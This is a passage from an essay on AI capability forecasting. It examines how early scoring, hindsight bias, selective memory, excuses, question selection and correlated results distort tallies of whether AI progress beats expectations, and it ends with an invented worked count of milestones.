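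The time-horizon forecasts show how quickly a group's forecast can be counted as too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR's result for Mythos exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were slightly higher and remained unresolved. Even if progress had stopped that day, nobody could have shown that those medians were too high before 31 December.

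Cotra's ten predictions about practical tasks were at an even earlier stage when she reviewed them in August. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she calls a prediction "falsified" once AI has done the task, even if she had given it an 80% chance of happening that year. Such a forecast makes success by the summer unsurprising, so it is a sign of faster progress only if she thought it unlikely by August. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her predictions, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. She judged no category to be behind, but that would have been hard to show with more than four months left.

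### When the bold claims fail first

Early scoring can also make people look too optimistic. Suppose ten people predict a breakthrough within five years, ten others say it will take at least 20, and it comes in year 12. The second group isn't proved wrong until then, so from year 5 to year 12 the record contains ten overestimates of AI and no underestimates. During those seven years, commentators can write that AI is always overhyped.

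Which kind of error appears first depends on the forecasts being tallied. If one group has forecast distant dates for many milestones, the first results will be the milestones that arrive early. But when many people have guessed the date of a single event, the earliest guesses will be the first proved wrong.

The AI Forecast Ledger is closer to the second kind. Its four misses were all bold claims with target dates of 2021 or 2025. In August 2026, seven other claims were open and didn't count towards the score. They included the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, which could be proved wrong early but can't be proved right for years. Several others are optimistic claims with later dates, such as a prediction that AI will pass every human test by 2029, so the Ledger's score could rise or fall as they come due.

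*AI 2027* could also fail early, because it gave figures for its first few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were able to grade it within a year, and found progress behind schedule. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2060 and says nothing about the years before then can't be graded that early. If AI had solved no famous mathematics problem by now, the researchers' forecast of 2054 would still be unresolved, and nobody would be citing it as a success.

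Asking everyone about the same near date removes the imbalance. Suppose an optimist gives a breakthrough a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 2%. If it doesn't happen by then, the optimist's surprisal is 1.3 bits and the sceptic's is 0.03 bits. If it does, they are 0.7 and 5.6 bits respectively. Both forecasts can be scored on the same day, so the sceptic doesn't have to wait until the 2030s to be proved right.

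## How hindsight and selective memory distort the record

A reviewer who waits for every forecast's deadline can still miscount surprises by relying on memory. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which makes each surprise look smaller. Selective memory affects which forecasts people recall, because a striking miss is easier to remember than a forecast that was about right.

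Suppose a group makes 100 forecasts about AI, of which 60 are about right, 20 are too low and 20 are too high. If people later remember half of the misses but only one in twenty of the accurate forecasts, they will recall ten forecasts that were too low, ten that were too high and three that were about right. Misses then make up 87% of what they remember instead of 40%, although the two kinds of miss are still equally common. If people instead remember half of the forecasts that were too low but only a tenth of those that were too high, they will recall ten of the first kind and two of the second. Hindsight bias would let people remember all 40 misses but make many of them seem too small to count.

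### One war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, and each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false.

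Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who read an ending rated it more likely than people who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

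Some of that increase could be sensible, since learning that the Gurkhas won teaches someone about how such wars go. So Fischhoff asked another class to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who hadn't seen an ending. Knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points, because they attributed their own new knowledge to people who didn't have it.

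The endings also changed which evidence seemed important to the students. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. A similar effect in AI would make an old trend line look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows that scores later rose sharply. None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to AI forecasts is an inference.

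### What students remembered about Nixon's trips

Before US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or a joint space programme with the Soviets. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked nearly 120 of the students to recall their estimates. The students also marked which events they believed had happened.

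For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% usually remembered giving lower ones, a result that could be due to chance. The first distortion was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), but the difference was only borderline significant.

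On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and then believed it had happened typically remembered giving it about 61%. This reduces the event's surprisal from 2.3 bits to 0.7. The exact figure is uncertain because few low-probability events happened, but the overall pattern is clear. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had.

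The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies this result to intelligence analysts, who "rarely appear--or allow themselves to appear--very surprised". The words "allow themselves" suggest a second cause, since an analyst may remember being surprised but prefer not to admit it.

Upward surprises about AI are usually events that happened, while downward surprises are usually events that didn't happen by the predicted date. If the Nixon study's difference between events that happened and events that didn't also holds for AI, people will forget more of their upward surprise than of their downward surprise. A tally based on recollection would then lean towards the conclusion that AI was overhyped. But Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that the difference came partly from Nixon's trips themselves, which were notable for what didn't happen.

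People can also remember disappointments as smaller than they were. PsyBlog's *Hindsight Bias* describes entrepreneurs who put their chance of success at 77.3% on average before starting out. After their businesses failed, they remembered having said 58.8%. At those averages, the surprisal of failure is 2.1 bits under the original estimate and 1.3 bits under the remembered one.

### How large the effect is

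Two reviews of the research give similar estimates of the size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

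An effect of 0.39 means that if one person knows the outcome and another doesn't, and both estimate how likely it was, the one who knows will give the higher estimate about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events than for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Only 12 of the 95 studies they analyzed were unpublished, so the average may be somewhat inflated.

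FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants try to ignore the outcome they had been told, and found an effect of 0.60. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that they also repeated a related 1977 study, this time with 608 participants, and found an effect of 0.40.

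Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tried the same experiment on 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. The combined effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), has the same unusual focus on symptoms of depression and a nearly identical summary of results, so it may well report the same data. The bias is very probably real, because so many other studies have found it, but its size varies too much to correct a count of AI surprises by subtracting a fixed number of points.

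Expertise may not protect AI researchers from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject, but that Guilbault and colleagues found no such relation in a larger set of studies with a stricter definition of expertise.

### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

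Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Someone can misremember a forecast, believe the outcome was bound to happen, or believe they personally could have foreseen it. The table applies these levels to Minerva's June 2022 score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, against a forecast of 12.7%.

| Level | What someone might say now | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted memory | "I said it would be about 40%" | Look up what they wrote in 2021 |
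| Inevitability | "With that much training on mathematics, it had to happen" | Give the 2021 evidence to people who don't know the result |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | Look for a forecast, and ask for dated forecasts of the next results |

A written forecast directly settles only the first claim. Someone may remember their 12.7% correctly and still insist that any competent person should have seen the result coming. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the three levels diverged, but admit that the evidence for their scheme is sparse.

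They also describe a motive that works in the opposite direction. People who feel responsible for a bad outcome often say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders more often say they knew all along. After an AI system causes harm, its developers would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their surprise, and outside critics would have a reason to play theirs down. Both accounts would be poor evidence of what either group had expected beforehand.

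A study of hindsight bias about AI could copy the Nixon study. LEAP already holds dated forecasts from hundreds of experts and members of the public, so its organisers could ask people to recall their 2025 answers before showing them the originals. In Fischhoff's other design, each group would read the same evidence from 2021 but be given a different final score. This would require a little-known benchmark, because most people interested in AI already know what happened on MATH.

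Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one. Two or three alternatives seem to work best, because someone who struggles to think of ten may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, so a forecast written down at the time is much safer than trying carefully to remember one.

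### Hofstadter and Bengio in 2023

Ajeya Cotra's 2023 article on language models quotes two well-known researchers who said recent progress had surprised them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had expected anything "even remotely like a human mind" to be hundreds of years away, and that he now felt "a certain kind of terror". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT.

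Hindsight bias makes these statements more credible in one respect. It should have shifted both men's memories towards the outcome, so if they still remember expecting much less, they probably did. By the same reasoning, a claim made in 2023 that ChatGPT was no surprise is less credible.

Public statements of surprise also call for caution because journalists and committees look for people with something striking to say, and a famous doubter changing his mind makes a better story than a researcher whose forecast was about right. A speaker who wants the public to take AI's dangers seriously also has a reason to stress how unexpected the progress was. Cotra heard similar surprise in private from many academics, but those who weren't surprised had less reason to say so.

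Both statements would be hard to score even if they were accurate. Hofstadter was talking about something like a human mind, and people still disagree about whether ChatGPT came close to that. Bengio gave no date or measure for what he had expected.

Unlike Hofstadter's and Bengio's recollections, a remark that Jacob Steinhardt published in 2021 can support a count, because it names the benchmark, the score and the year, and readers can check it without trusting his memory. After seeing the forecasts in his contest, he was surprised that forecasters expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and wasn't sure that even the top end of his own range would have included 50%. Minerva passed 50% in 2022, three years before the deadline. If the top of his range was his 90th percentile, the result carried at least 3.3 bits of surprisal for him, and more if he would have given that score an even lower chance by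 2022.

Written forecasts and recollections agree that progress in 2022 exceeded expectations. The forecasts are the stronger evidence for this, and the recollections mainly add detail. For abilities that nobody forecast in writing, recollections may be the only evidence. They can show that some people were surprised, but they give little indication of how many or by how much.

### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

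People who remember their forecasts correctly can still explain away the misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics and questioned the experts again once the outcomes were clear. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. The investment-research site CXO Advisory summarises the experts' defences described in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* as "off on timing, close call, bad luck".

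Tetlock found that experts who had been more confident were more likely to defend their failed forecasts, and that those who defended themselves strongly tended not to become less confident afterwards. But he did not call every defence an excuse, since some forecasts do fail by bad luck.

An error that everyone makes can vanish from the record. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives expected Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, to reform as radically as he did. Afterwards, almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, who had thought the Soviet system could not change, now said that American pressure had forced it to.

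The table shows how the same defences could remove well-known misses from a tally of AI forecasts. The forecasters may not have used these defences. Christiano, for example, accepted that he had lost.

| Forecast | Surprise | A defence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion within ten years | Downward | Timing: it happened, after 39 years |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Downward | Timing: some teams at Anthropic were already there |
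| McLau: 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2025 | Downward | Almost right: it came just over eight months late |
| AI researchers, 2024: long-standing mathematics problems by about 2054 | Upward | Timing: they did expect AI to solve them |
| Hypermind, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Upward | Almost right: the best published score was 6.9% two days before the deadline |
| Christiano, 2022: 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Upward | Bad luck: events with an 8% chance sometimes happen |

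A reviewer who excuses only the forecasters who expected too much will count three upward surprises and no downward ones. Excusing only those who expected too little leaves three downward surprises and no upward ones, and accepting all six defences leaves no surprises.

The timing defence should never remove a miss, because a capability surprise is by definition about what AI could do by a certain date. But it can make the record more informative. "Eight months late" and "29 years late" are very different errors, and a tally that calls both "wrong" loses that difference.

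The defense that a forecast was almost right is harder to dismiss, because the MATH score did stay low until days before the deadline. But narrow successes would then need the same treatment. The companies that won Olympiad gold solved just enough problems to get it, so anyone who predicted a gold medal was almost wrong. A reviewer who adjusts only the narrow misses, counting them as successes, will make the forecasters look better than they were.

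Bad luck is a good explanation for one miss, and we can test it against a long record. If a forecaster gives an 8% chance to each of 20 independent events, one or two should happen. The chance of five or more is only about 2%, so if that many happen, the forecaster needs an explanation other than bad luck.

### When a solved task stops counting

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop seeing a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 was not generally intelligent, and chess lost much of its standing as a test of intelligence.

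In that case, people had good reason to change their minds, because the machine's victory had shown that chess was an overrated test of intelligence. But this should not change the score of any forecast about chess. Simon and Newell's forecast was still 29 years too early.

MATH is a less clear case. The students who tried it for its developers scored between 40% and 90%, which made it look very hard for people. In a November 2023 comment on Cotra's article, Matthew Barnett noted that the students had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. After looking through the problems, he concluded that many, perhaps most, were routine.

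The test allowed only three minutes per problem, which supports Barnett's comment, even though it came more than a year after Minerva's result and could look like the AI effect. If he is right, Minerva's score is less impressive as a sign of mathematical talent but just as large a surprise, because the forecasters could have looked through the same problems in 2021. The forecast may have been so low partly because they overrated the problems' difficulty.

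The AI effect can hide a surprise or correct a mistake, depending on what the observer expected success at the task to show. Suppose a doctor gives AI a 10% chance of passing a medical exam by a certain year, and is sure that any system able to pass could run a clinic. A system passes but can't run a clinic. The doctor is surprised upward by 3.3 bits about the exam and downward about what passing means. A tally omits the upward surprise if the exam is dropped because "it was never real medicine", and the downward one if only the pass is recorded.

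If someone said in advance that an exam would prove little, they aren't changing their standards when they dismiss a machine's pass. But only a record from before the result can distinguish them from someone who began to belittle the exam after the machine passed it.

### Which misses people repeat

People probably remember striking misses better than accurate forecasts. Showing this for AI would require a complete list of forecasts, drawn up before anyone knew the results. A researcher could then count how often articles and talks mention each forecast. If memory is selective, they should mention large misses more often than accurate forecasts on equally important subjects. The subjects must be equally important because a large miss about a major ability deserves more attention than a correct guess about a minor one.

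Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest is a small example of how accurate forecasts get left out of later accounts. For June 2022, the forecasts were 37.6 points too low on MATH and 10.4 too low on MMLU, but the two on computer vision each missed by less than four points. Cotra's article discusses MATH and MMLU and mentions the vision questions only in a footnote, without their results. That is reasonable in an article about language models, but someone who knows the contest only from the article will think its average miss was 24 points, when across all four benchmarks it was 13.5. The omitted results also include the only forecast that was too high, so the errors look more one-sided as well as larger.

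The comments under the article show how examples spread. One reader recalled a chart of experts failing to foresee exponential growth. Asked for its source, he said he hadn't read the article it came from but had seen the chart "a bunch of times before". Another reader replied with a chart on transport, where he said experts consistently overestimate. Both charts may be accurate, but neither shows how often experts in general err in the direction it illustrates.

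People who think others underestimate AI tend to cite MATH, the Olympiad gold medal and FrontierMath. Sceptics tend to cite Simon and Newell on chess, Hinton on radiologists and the promised office agents of 2025. Hardly anyone on either side mentions RE-Bench, where the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right.

Selective memory would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary argument, since writers choose examples that support their case even when they remember the others. To tell the two apart, researchers could privately ask optimists and sceptics to list every AI forecast they remember and its result, with a small payment for each correct answer. If both groups gave similar lists, the one-sided examples in their articles would reflect choice rather than memory.

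## From single surprises to a fair count

Even with a complete record of forecasts, we have to add up the surprises before we can say whether AI tends to beat expectations or fall short of them. The total will mislead if the questions are an unrepresentative sample of what AI might do, or if ten of the results come from one advance.

### Which questions people ask

People prefer to write forecasting questions they can score. In the August review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that she chose her milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems". A likely reason is that developers can train a system intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and such tasks also make good forecasting questions. A computer can check the answer to an Olympiad problem, but not whether someone is running a hospital ward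 well.

The surprises on a list of checkable tasks don't have to be mostly upward, because forecasters who know that such tasks suit AI will expect higher scores on them. But forecasters don't always allow fully for this advantage. The forecaster behind Redwood Research's estimate expected AI to do better on easy-to-verify software tasks but underestimated the gap about fivefold. Even when forecasters do allow for the advantage, a tally of checkable tasks is poor evidence about work that is hard to specify.

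The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that a fair test of expertise needs questions in a "Goldilocks zone of difficulty". Asking who will be US president in 25 years favors people who think forecasting is impossible, while asking whether North Korea is a greater nuclear proliferation risk than Iceland makes anyone look skilled. In AI, a list of unlikely milestones has a similar effect. If forecasters correctly give each of 20 independent milestones a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. A milestone that happens carries 4.3 bits of surprisal and makes a good headline, while one that doesn't happen carries only 0.07 bits.

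### Opposite errors in one tournament

The mix of questions can matter a great deal, as shown by a set of forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in various research fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

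For each question, Prieto calculated the result's percentile in the Metaculus forecast, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, which is what an unbiased forecaster would produce. The overall result looked unbiased because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that. In a regression, benchmarks differed significantly from each of the other three categories.

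With errors like these, the choice of questions can determine whether most results beat the median forecast. Suppose results beat it on 70% of benchmark questions but only 35% of the others. On a list of 30 benchmark questions and ten others, 61% of results would beat the median forecast. With ten benchmark questions and 30 others, the figure would be 44%.

Only the benchmark questions were about what AI systems can do, so the capability surprises in this tournament were mostly upward. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. The computing questions included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions had deadlines that fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, or shortly afterwards,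 so the result applies to an earlier period.

### Separate tallies for money and attention

Besides the five benchmarks, the 2025 AI Digest survey asked about AI companies' revenue and about public concern. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%. Counting these two results with the benchmarks would add one surprise above the forecast and one below it, although neither measures what an AI system could do.

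Revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, as well as capability, so it can surge while capability disappoints, or the reverse. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models have become impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, since even this optimistic group had expected far less revenue. Testing Patel's idea requires counting capability results separately from revenue and adoption results, so forecasts of revenue and adoption belong in a separate tally.

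Some questions are hard to classify because the answer depends partly on what a company's models can do and partly on what the company decides. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These probabilities implied one or two rises, but all three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be answered because OpenAI dropped the category. Whoever runs a count should decide beforehand how to classify such questions and how to treat any that become unanswerable.

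### A million forecasts

Errors can cancel out in very large samples too. In October 2026, the journal PNAS published a study by a Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, describes the aim as finding out how much of the future people can know. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the team compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and had horizons ranging from a few hours to several years.

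Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, even a quarter of the way through a question's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because they better distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Calibration was worse within particular subjects, however. Probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections.

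The technology result counts against the idea that forecasters always expect too little, but it is weak evidence about AI. NEWSru.co.il reports neither the size of the error nor a separate figure for AI. Some technology questions may also be about whether a company will launch a product by a certain date, and a late launch doesn't show that the product couldn't work.

Early-arrival bias can't explain the result. The team used only settled questions, which should make forecasts look too low, but the technology forecasts looked too high. The reward timing that Hoga and Lehmann described is a better candidate, since elections have fixed dates but wars and technical advances don't. This is a guess, and people may instead expect too much of new technology.

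*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) also found large differences between subjects in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so traders read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. On Kalshi, political contracts at that price paid out about 89% of the time and weather contracts about 69%. Someone who pooled the two could get an average close to 75% and wrongly conclude that the price was right for both.

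Le's method separates a lean in one direction from general over- or underconfidence. If p is the market's probability and q is how often such events happen, the method fits

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

With a = 0 and b = 1, the market is calibrated. If b is above 1, its probabilities are too close to 50%, and if b is below 1, they are too extreme. The value of a shows whether the probabilities lean too high or too low. For questions like "will AI do this by that date?", a = −0.4 with b = 1 would mean that only 40% of the events given a 50% chance happened, so forecasters had expected too much. Le's six subject areas don't include technology, so they don't provide a value for AI.

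### When twenty results are worth two

A large set of contracts may provide much less evidence than it seems to, because many of them depend on the same event. One election can settle dozens of contracts in a night. When Le made a conservative adjustment for this, roughly half of the apparent variation in b turned out to be noise. AI forecasts have the same problem when one strong model raises scores on many benchmarks.

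Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average. Suppose n surprises have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of r with one another. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent surprises it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty questions with r = 0.5 give 20 / 10.5, or 1.9. They carry about as much information as two independent questions.

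| Average correlation | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between questions. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, and at 0.1 it is ten.

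The formula uses the correlation between the forecasters' errors, not the correlation between benchmark scores. Epoch AI suggests that scores on the five survey benchmarks rise together because they all reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who expected this shared rise could still make unrelated errors on each benchmark. In 2025, the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on Cybench.

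One year's results can't show how strongly forecast errors are linked. If an unexpectedly good model lifts five scores ten points above their forecasts, the results look the same as if the forecasters always guess ten points low. It takes several years of forecasts to tell these two explanations apart, so more years of forecasts are more useful than extra benchmarks in a single year.

Forecasters can also state in advance how closely they think two outcomes are linked. Suppose someone gives each of two milestones a 30% chance, but would raise the second to 65% on hearing that AI had reached the first. The implied correlation is (65 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 0.5.

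### Direction and size

The simplest test of direction is the sign test, which counts results above and below the median forecast and ignores how far away they were. If forecasters have no bias, each result is as likely to be above as below. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark results were above the median and one was below. Five fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven with probability 12/32, so the two-sided p-value is 0.375. Even if all five results had been above the median, the p-value would have been 0.0625, so with only five questions this test could not have given a statistically significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold.

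Two of the four results above the median, those for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, were also very close to it. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. If both results had been slightly lower, the count would have been two above and three below.

Measuring the size of each surprise helps with near-ties like these, but the five benchmarks need a common scale. One option is to divide the actual rise in each score by the rise that the median forecast implied. The ratio was 1.74 for Cybench, 1.35 for OSWorld, 1.06 for RE-Bench, 1.02 for FrontierMath and 0.78 for SWE-bench Verified. On average, scores rose 19% more than forecast, or 5% more if Cybench is excluded.

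The sizes therefore suggest a modest upward surprise that came mostly from one benchmark, which the four-to-one count doesn't show. They don't make the direction much more certain, since the signed-rank test, which gives larger misses more weight, has a p-value of 0.31. Both tests assume independent results, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A convincing sign test needs many more questions. If the true share of results above the median is 70%, the test needs about 47 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the true share is 60%, it needs almost 200.

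A count of directions also leaves out how large the misses were. In the Metaculus tournament, when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five of the results below the median would be that low. Prieto adds that the biggest misses didn't look like near misses in which a new paper upset the forecast the day before the deadline.

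### An invented count from start to finish

Suppose a research group wants to know whether AI researchers expect too much of AI or too little. In January 2027 it publishes a list of 20 milestones in five kinds of work, with the criteria for each and the name of a judge who has made no forecasts. The observer is a panel of 60 researchers. For each milestone, the panel gives a median probability that AI will reach it by the end of each year up to 2031. The first count is at the end of 2028, and its baseline is the panel's probabilities for that date.

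The group also decides in advance how to treat related results. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between milestones in the same kind of work and none between different kinds, based on the panel's answers about linked milestones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the panel gives every milestone within a kind the same probability.

| Kind of work | Milestones | Chance of each by end of 2028 | Expected | Reached | Difference |
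|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Software | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 3 | +1.0 |
| Video | 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Office work | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Household robots | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 20 | | 7.2 | 9 | +1.8 |

A reviewer who looked only at the nine milestones AI had reached would find that all nine came on or before their median dates. The full count also includes the eleven unreached milestones, using the probabilities the panel gave them, even though their final deadline is three years away. On that count, AI reached nine milestones when the panel expected about seven.

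The next question is how often a perfectly calibrated panel would see a difference like that. If all 20 milestones were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be 2.1. With the assumed correlations it is 3.3, so the list gives about as much information as eight independent milestones would. The group models these correlations with a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for correlated yes-or-no outcomes. Under this model, a calibrated panel would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing between three and eleven milestones reached, and about a one-in-three chance of seeing nine or more. The total therefore gives no good reason to think the panel tended to overestimate or underestimate progress.

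Mathematics looks more striking. If each success had a 30% chance and the outcomes were independent, four or more successes out of five would happen 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes, the chance rises to 19%. Anyone who singles out mathematics after seeing the table has also picked the most surprising of its five rows.

A fair summary would report that AI was 3.5 milestones ahead of the panel's expectations in mathematics and software and 1.7 behind in the other three kinds of work, and that the net difference was well within the range of chance. It would also show how much the result depends on which milestones are listed. AI reached nine milestones against 6.2 expected if the household robots are excluded, but fell behind, with five against 5.7, if mathematics is excluded.

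The group should treat the assumed correlations the same way, since it could be wrong about them. If the correlation between different kinds of work is just 0.1, perhaps because one general model helps with all of them, the standard deviation rises from 3.3 to 4.2.

Evidence builds up slowly, even in an honest count of this size. If every two-year round ended 1.8 milestones above expectation, it would take about 13 rounds to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Covering more kinds of work would speed this up, as long as they were separate, but adding more mathematics problems would help much less.

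### Questions nobody asked

Fixing the list beforehand excludes from the count every ability that nobody thought to ask about, and the largest surprises may be among them. People write questions about developments they can already imagine, so a count could accurately track all 20 milestones on a list written in 2027 and still miss the most important ability AI gained by 2028.

People can also miss downward surprises when nobody has asked about an ability in advance. In August, Cotra wrote that organising a child's birthday party "feels like it really should be super easy right now", but she couldn't find a clear case of AI doing it. If she hadn't put it on her list in January, few people would have noticed that AI still wasn't visibly doing it. Unexpected abilities are more likely to make news than the absence of abilities everybody took for granted, so adding memorable cases to the count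 afterwards would bias it towards upward surprises.

The best reply is to make the list much wider and then measure what it still misses. The organisers could draw tasks at random from a catalogue of what people do at work, including tasks that need a human judge, instead of thinking them up themselves. Forecasting that many tasks used to be impractical. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that hiring superforecasters took weeks and thousands of dollars, and that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which makes it practical to forecast thousands of tasks.

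Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less traditional questions. Using an AI forecaster also means that the count measures how much events surprised that system, so it can't show whether researchers or ministers expected too little. To find that out, the organisers would still need people to answer a random sample of the same questions.

To measure what the list misses, the organisers could ask outsiders at the end of 2028 to name the ten most important new abilities of the previous two years, without showing them the list. The count would cover most of what mattered if eight of the ten were on the list, but if only two were, a balanced total would be weak evidence of whether AI had surprised people overall.

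In January 2027, the panel could also forecast how many of those ten abilities will be missing from its list. A member who predicts two when seven turn out to be missing has underestimated how much she would fail to imagine, and that error can be dated and measured like any other forecasting error. It still wouldn't show what she would have predicted about each missing ability, so the panel should report the seven alongside its count of surprises without adding them to it.
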